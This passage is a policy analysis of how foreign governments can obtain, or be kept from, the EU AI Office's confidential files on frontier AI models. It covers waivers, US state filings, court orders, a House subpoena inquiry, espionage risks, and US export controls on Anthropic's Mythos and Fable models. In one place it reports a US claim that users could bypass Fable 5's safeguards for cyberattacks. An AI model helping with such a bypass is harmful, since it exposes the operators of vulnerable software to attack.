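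Article 78(5) does not apply because the AI Office is not involved, so it does not matter that neither institute is clearly a regulator. Canada could learn the result of a British pathogen test this way and still be unable to obtain the EU's file on the same model.

### A provider's consent

A provider could instead agree to let the AI Office share its file, much as merging companies waive confidentiality so that competition authorities can exchange information. No AI provider is publicly known to have done so.

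A willing company could send the report to a foreign regulator itself, but a waiver would also let the regulator and the AI Office discuss it. The regulator could check that it had received the same version as the Office, and the Office could explain which claims it doubted. After an incident such as the July break-ins, comparing what each had received might reveal that a company had told one authority more than the other.

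Consent may also get around the requirement in Article 78(5) that the recipient be a regulator. If the owner of a secret agrees to let Britain's AI Security Institute see it, the secret is arguably no longer confidential to the institute. But the provider can waive only its own interests, so the Office could still withhold its internal analysis, and could withhold the pathogen results on security grounds.

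A sensible waiver would name the recipient, the documents, the permitted use and an end date. Companies would also want the right to withdraw the waiver for later exchanges.

### Filings in California and New York

American states have begun to demand some of the information that the Code of Practice covers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee it.

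| Subject | What the AI Office receives | What the states require |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of a released model | All relevant test results, with methods and samples | A public summary, with trade secrets removed |
| Models used only inside the company | No separate report, and the Act may not apply | California: a confidential summary of catastrophic risks, normally every three months |
| Architecture, training methods and six-month plans | Required of signatories | Not required |
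| Serious incidents | A report within two to 15 days from signatories | California: within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; New York: within 72 hours |

For released models, the state filings are a poor substitute for a Model Report. A Californian official would learn what the company concluded from its assessment of biological risk, but would probably not see the model's answers.

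The exception is internal models, where the AI Office's legal position is weakest. California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of the catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its models. In OpenAI's case, the July break-ins involved an internal model. The summary's usefulness depends on the quality of the underlying assessment, but California has a clearer right to request one than the AI Office does.

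California may pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. It must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Neither state's law provides for sending filings to other countries. According to The Straits Times, President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. It is not clear which law would support this demand.

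Other countries can pass similar laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose models are trained with very large amounts of computing power to report to the science ministry on how they manage risks. Such a law works only if companies want to stay in the country's market and the government has staff who can assess the reports.

### Court orders

In a lawsuit, American courts can order a company to produce documents even if it has given copies to a foreign regulator. People suing cartels have repeatedly sought documents that the members gave the Commission. Judges weigh how important the documents are, how specific the request is, where the information came from, whether the plaintiff can get it another way, and what each country's interests are. The US Supreme Court set out these factors in 1987 in *Aérospatiale*, a case about evidence in France.

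US courts have ruled both ways on requests for documents from Commission investigations. In 2002 a court in Washington ordered companies in a vitamins cartel case to hand over their submissions to the Commission, despite the Commission's objection. Later judges deferred more to the Commission. A Californian court refused a similar request in a rubber chemicals case in 2007. In 2010 a New York judge overturned an order to produce the Commission's preliminary findings on payment card fees and the record of a closed hearing. The plaintiffs in that case had already obtained much evidence directly from the companies.

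A provider could rely on the later cases to protect its Model Report, and the Commission would probably support it. Judges in cartel cases accepted that companies might stop confessing if plaintiffs could read their confessions. That argument would be a little weaker for a Model Report, because a signatory of the Code has promised to deliver its report anyway.

Even if the provider won that point completely, it might not help much. The refusals protected documents written by or for the Commission, but courts routinely order companies to produce business records that would exist without any regulator. Someone suing over a death linked to the model could request the raw results of the pathogen test without mentioning the AI Office. A judge would normally let only the lawyers and experts in the case read them, so a foreign government could see them only if it were a party or used its own powers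 of investigation.

The US government can order AI companies to give it information directly. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions for children. The agency could use the same type of order to ask about other risks, within the limits of its role in consumer protection and competition.

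Another American statute allows, but does not require, courts to help parties to foreign proceedings obtain evidence in the United States. Microsoft tried to use it in 2006 to get documents about its rivals' contacts with the Commission, and courts in California, Massachusetts and New York all refused. A foreign AI regulator with a genuine case of its own might do better, particularly if it asked for test records and not for the company's correspondence with the Commission.

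A court could also order whoever stores the documents to hand them over. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can require an American cloud company to produce data it controls, even if the servers are in Europe. The Commission has not said publicly where it keeps Model Reports. If it used an American cloud service, it could reduce the risk by encrypting the files and holding the keys itself.

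### The House Judiciary Committee

The US Congress has so far obtained more information about the Commission's dealings with technology companies than has emerged from any court case about AI. Its inquiry is about speech on online platforms under the Digital Services Act, but the same method would work equally well for information about AI models.

In February 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, for their communications with foreign governments, according to Reuters' *US House panel subpoenas tech giants over foreign communications*. The committee's Republican chair, Jim Jordan, wanted to know how far foreign governments had limited Americans' access to lawful speech. By March 2026 the list had grown to include OpenAI, according to CADE's *US lawmaker probes EU contacts with tech firms over alleged speech restrictions*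 (2026).

The companies handed over thousands of internal documents and communications with the Commission and member states, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech*. Committee staff used them in two public reports. The first was *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025). The second, which the committee announced in *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), described more than 100 closed-door meetings between the Commission and platforms since at least 2020. In January 2026 the committee's Republicans said they had also used a subpoena to obtain the Commission's decision against X (Salcedo, 2026, *EU’s Fine Against X Criticized by House Judiciary Republicans*).

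The Commission rejects the accusation of censorship, and the committee's reading of the documents is partisan. But the committee still got the documents, and the Commission's duty of secrecy didn't prevent this because the committee asked the companies for them.

Some of the companies may not have minded the subpoenas. The committee says they are necessary so that companies can disclose documents "without interference by foreign governments". A platform that resents EU regulation can hand its correspondence to sympathetic politicians and tell EU regulators that it had no choice. An AI provider in a dispute with the AI Office could have an incentive to do the same.

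Commission officials appear to have responded by putting less in writing. According to press reports that the committee cites, Prabhat Agarwal, who leads enforcement of the Digital Services Act, told other regulators that colleagues had moved from email to an encrypted app. Many had set their messages to delete automatically. The House Judiciary Committee (2026) told TikTok in a letter that its subpoena was "continuing in nature" and covered those messages too.

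Making fewer notes of its phone calls would not protect the AI Office, because the provider writes the Model Report and keeps a copy, usually in the United States. There is no public sign that the committee has asked for such a report. If it did, the comity arguments that persuaded judges in competition cases would carry much less weight, since courts rarely block a congressional subpoena that serves a legislative purpose. The US Constitution also protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they disclose in their official work, so a committee could publish a trade secret without paying damages.

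House subpoenas lapse when a new Congress begins, and the next one begins on 3 January 2027 with a Democratic majority. It will probably care less about the Digital Services Act, but a committee drafting AI legislation might find a Model Report far more useful than Jordan would have.

### Leaks and espionage

Foreign governments can also try to steal information they cannot request. Secrecy law does little to deter their intelligence services, whose staff European courts normally cannot reach, though it can deter officials and evaluators who would face punishment at home.

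Every voluntary route adds people and computers that an intruder could target. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied the risks of giving outside evaluators access to frontier models. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* summarises the study's main finding, that terms of access vary widely between countries, companies and agreements. Evaluators have no common framework for granting or revoking access and no standard way to manage passwords and other credentials. A test result could leak through a contractor even if the government protected its own copy perfectly.

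The AI Office would be an attractive target because it should receive Model Reports from every signatory with a model in the riskiest class, while each company holds only its own secrets. Reading the reports on providers' servers would avoid putting them all in one place, but the Office would then depend on providers for access to its own evidence.

### How close each government can get

The United States could assemble something close to an EU file on most leading models without asking the AI Office. CAISI can test the model, California can pass on incident reports, and a congressional committee could demand the Model Report. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the June order would also give the US government a preview before any other partner. There is no public evidence that American officials have combined all of these sources for a single model, and CAISI's small budget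 suggests that they may not have the staff to do it often.

How much a foreign government can learn without the AI Office depends on where the companies are. Most of the providers that interest the AI Office have their headquarters, staff and records within reach of American law, and they want good relations with the government that regulates their exports and buys their products. The EU's files on those companies would therefore add fairly little to what the American government could find out itself. Its files on Chinese providers that sell in Europe might be much more useful to American officials, who have no comparable leverage over those companies.

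China is in roughly the opposite position. It can question its own developers and requires them to register their public generative AI services. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so China cannot use market access as leverage, and it has no testing agreement with them. Its remaining sources on American models are published material, indirect use of the products, and espionage.

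Britain has the most access to test results after the United States, and may know more than the United States about some dangerous capabilities because its institute has a larger budget. It relies on companies to share any other information voluntarily. Canada may receive part of what Britain learns.

A country such as Kenya, which signed the Finnish and Norwegian call but has no frontier developer, has very little to bargain with. It could demand information as a condition of selling AI products there, but a provider might leave a small market rather than hand over its research plans. Unless a better-informed government chooses to brief it, Kenya will mostly have to rely on what companies publish.

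## Can a provider's home government keep information from the AI Office?

American control over the leading AI companies also affects what the AI Office receives. If the US government stops a company from sending the Office a test result, the Office can't share that result with Japan or Canada, even under a perfect confidentiality arrangement. The US government may also allow the transfer only on certain conditions, such as a ban on sharing the result further.

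In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models from every foreign national. Nothing public suggests that the order kept any document from the AI Office. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the EU body waiting for access to one of the models. But the legal reasoning behind the order could also apply to the documents that providers must give the Office.

### The dispute over Mythos

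Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that roughly 200 organisations received it through a programme called Glasswing. The programme was meant to let them fix flaws before attackers found them. Most of the organisations were American companies, such as Amazon and JPMorganChase, and none was an EU body.

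That month the Commission asked about the model's systemic risks under the AI Act, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, which relays a Courthouse News report. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access to the model itself. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

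OpenAI took the opposite approach. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for the company, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. The company also began contacting member states. OpenAI had a commercial reason to make the offer while its main rival was under pressure, but the offer was still useful to the EU.

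Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May. *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald, cites one person familiar with the plans as saying the US government would probably have to approve any access for the EU. If that is right, the US government had influence over EU access before it issued any formal order.

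On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA join Glasswing. Pisonero Hernández explains in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on terms for "secure access" on the European side.

They had not finished when the US Commerce Department intervened on 12 June. Days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a less powerful relative of the new Mythos 5, to the public. A letter from the department required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The company could not distinguish foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it disabled both models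 for everyone.

Some early users kept the older preview. ENISA had probably never had access, although Constantin's article describes it as "cut off". On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

By then the US government was relaxing the order. A second letter, dated 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Mythos 5 returned to a small approved group on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

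ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited until September for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 10 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA had the model and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had given ENISA its latest models earlier.

The order explains only part of the delay, because it fully blocked access for less than three weeks, while ENISA waited more than three months after the offer. Security negotiations and informal American control may each explain some of the rest. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the US government now had to approve the partner lists for both companies' restricted models. The White House called the scheme voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Even after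 ENISA received Mythos 5, it had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

### Requests instead of orders

The US government has also obtained delays by asking for them. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

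In September the White House applied the same approach to an ally. Politico reported on the 24th that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan notes. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, although it had worked with the institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch.

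On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times reported that neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented, so the Telegraph's report is the only source for the reversal.

Nobody appears to have reported a similar request about the EU. But the EU was in much the same position as Britain over Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had limited the model to American organisations while it discussed wider access with the US government. The reported reversal concerned only Britain, and it is unclear whether ENISA has since received the model.

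### Using a model and inspecting it

ENISA's access does not give the AI Office what the AI Act entitles it to. A cybersecurity agency that runs Mythos 5 can look for flaws in European software and learn a good deal about the model's abilities, but that access does not include the Model Report, which contains the company's reasons for releasing the model and its plans for the next six months.

| | Use of a model | Documents | Evaluation |
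|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ENISA tests Mythos 5 | The Office reads a Model Report | The Commission examines a model's weights |
| Basis | The company's offer | The Act and the Code of Practice | A Commission decision under the Act |
| Can the provider refuse? | Yes | Not if it owes the document | Not without risking a fine |
| Effect of an order like the one in June | Requires a licence | Unclear, but technical passages may need a licence | Would very probably require a licence |

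The Act's duties depend on whether the model is on the EU market. A provider places a model on that market by supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Fable 5 met that test while it was publicly available in Europe. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic should have sent the Office a Model Report by the time it released the model.

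The restricted version of Mythos is a harder case. A preview for mainly American companies might not count, although one European customer or a multinational's European office could be enough to make it count. ENISA's free access might count too, but Anthropic could argue that lending a model to a public agency for testing is not a commercial activity.

A home government can therefore withhold the most information from the AI Office by keeping the model out of Europe. The provider then does not have to submit a Model Report, and the exemption for research and development may cover whatever it does with the model at home. The provider loses sales, and the EU knows least about the model, even though someone could still use it against a European hospital.

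### Could an export order cover a Model Report?

The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It relied both on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying that rule to every foreigner as unprecedented.

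The law firm also doubts two other parts of the government's reasoning. The Commerce Department had apparently never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated remote access to the models as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

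If the reasoning is sound, it could apply to documents as well. American export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model is such an item, the passages of a Model Report on its architecture and training techniques may count as technology. The success rate in the pathogen test probably would not, because nobody could use it to build or run the model. The model's answers in that test raise a separate problem, since American rules already restrict some know-how about producing dangerous pathogens.

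American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A Commission official who read the report in San Francisco, or on the provider's American server, would need the same licence as one who received it in Brussels.

The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A company that tests whether its model can help design such a weapon might therefore generate answers it cannot lawfully show the AI Office. Cases like this are presumably why the Code lets signatories redact a Model Report where national security law requires it.

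For models already on sale, though, the order may come too late to withhold some of the information. Article 54 of the AI Act requires most non-EU providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation available to the Office. American officials might still claim control over that copy, but the Office could request it from the representative, who is in the EU and has a duty to supply it.

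### What the provider and the Commission can do

The Act, which binds providers wherever they are based, has no exception for foreign export controls or secrecy orders. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exemption depends on the system's use, so it would not cover a commercial model merely because a foreign government considers a test result sensitive.

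The Code only partly addresses the conflict. Because it is voluntary, its permission to redact Model Reports cannot limit the Commission's legal powers. A signatory that follows the Code exactly could still be fined for an incomplete answer if the Commission formally requests the redacted passages. The permission also doesn't cover a company that withholds information because the White House asked it to, since a request is not a law.

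A provider caught between the two governments has four main options:

- It can apply for an American licence and tell the Office what it is withholding in the meantime.
- It can challenge the American order in court, as Anthropic's customer did.
- It can stop offering the model in the EU, although this would not cancel duties it already owes.
- It can disobey one of the governments.

An American provider that cannot obey both its own government and the Commission will almost certainly disobey the Commission. A wilful breach of American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, while a breach of the AI Act can bring a fine for the company. Article 101 applies its usual maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, to refusals to provide information or access. Lawfare gives the maximum for these refusals as 1% or €7.5 million, which appears to be a mistake.

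The size of the fine would probably depend on how hard the provider had tried to comply. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate. A provider that applied for a licence at once and listed the passages it was withholding would have a good case for a small fine or none, while one that never applied would struggle to argue that it had no choice.

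EU courts have been reluctant to excuse companies that rely on foreign law. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), American exporters argued that US law protected their price agreements. The Court of Justice found no real conflict between US and EU law, because US law had allowed the agreements but had not required them. A provider under an export order would be in a stronger position, since American law would forbid the transfer.

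Nuctech, a Chinese company that makes security scanners, has tried something closer to that argument. In 2024 its European subsidiaries told the EU's General Court that Chinese law prevented them from handing over employees' emails stored in China, which the Commission wanted for an investigation into foreign subsidies. The court's president refused to suspend the Commission's demand, and the subsidiaries lost their appeal in 2025. These were interim rulings, but they suggest that a provider would need precise evidence of what its home country's law forbids.

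Restricting or recalling the model is the Commission's strongest sanction but the least attractive here, because European customers would lose access to the model, as they did when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June. Binding commitments would do more good. A provider could commit to seeking a licence by a certain date and meanwhile give the Office test scores, a description of the safeguards and a list of what it had left out.

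The Commission could also appoint American experts to evaluate the model inside the United States. An order that bars only foreigners from using the model might not apply to these experts, and they could send the Commission their conclusions without the technical detail. The Commerce Department might object that they were acting for a foreign body, so the Commission would be wise to ask the department first.

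### Washington's case and Brussels' reply

The Trump administration defended the June order as an emergency measure. It believed that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior official told Politico that the White House had used export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

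The public evidence for an emergency is weak. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company found that other public models could do the same. Nearly 80 security executives and experts urged the government to lift the order, arguing that it took good tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. The head of the US export-control agency later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place or was required (S&P Global (2026)).

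The US government's reason for delaying British tests is more persuasive. It wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and an official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A model that can find thousands of software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and each additional user increases the risk of theft. But European hospitals and power companies run much of the same software, so the delay leaves them exposed for longer.

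The Commission accepted that the models raise serious cybersecurity concerns, but its spokesman said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Virkkunen said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", and used the episode to argue for less dependence on foreign technology (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

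These arguments concern who may use a model. The Commission has a stronger claim to documents, because it can say that any company selling a model to Europeans must let the EU's regulator check it. The US government could hardly call that unreasonable, since it wants to test models before its allies do. It could still argue that the Office should not see everything, particularly if the Office might share the information with other countries.

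No trade agreement settles this question. In a framework on "fair and reciprocal" trade announced in August 2025, the EU and the US promise to work towards recognising each other's cybersecurity requirements. That could spare companies from testing a product twice, but it does not entitle a regulator to a file that the other side has restricted. The framework's passage on AI chips also mentions the EU's plans to align its technology security rules with American ones. The German Marshall Fund wants a transatlantic working group on frontier AI to resolve disputes over export controls, because no such forum exists.

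### Conditions on what gets through

Even if the US government allowed a provider to send information to the AI Office, it could limit what the Office does with it. American export law also covers re-exports, meaning transfers from one foreign country to another, and the June letter expressly included them. For example, the Commerce Department might license a provider to send the technical passages of its Model Report to the Commission. If the Commission later wanted to share them with a Korean regulator under Article 78(5), the US government would probably expect it to get permission.

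The Commission could reply that American export law does not bind an EU institution. Even if that argument succeeded, the United States might refuse the next licence, so in practice the Commission would have a strong reason to ask for American permission before sharing the information. Sharing under Article 78(5) is optional, so the Commission could comply with an American condition without breaching the Act.

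The rules are clearer for classified information. Under a 2007 agreement, the EU may not release classified material from the US government to a third party without American consent. If an American agency tested a model in a classified setting and gave the Commission the results, the Commission would need that consent to pass them on. The agreement would not cover the provider's own account of a similar test unless the US government had classified it too.

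The Office would therefore need to record any conditions on the material when it arrives. Otherwise, an official answering a foreign regulator's request two years later might not know that sharing some passages required American permission.
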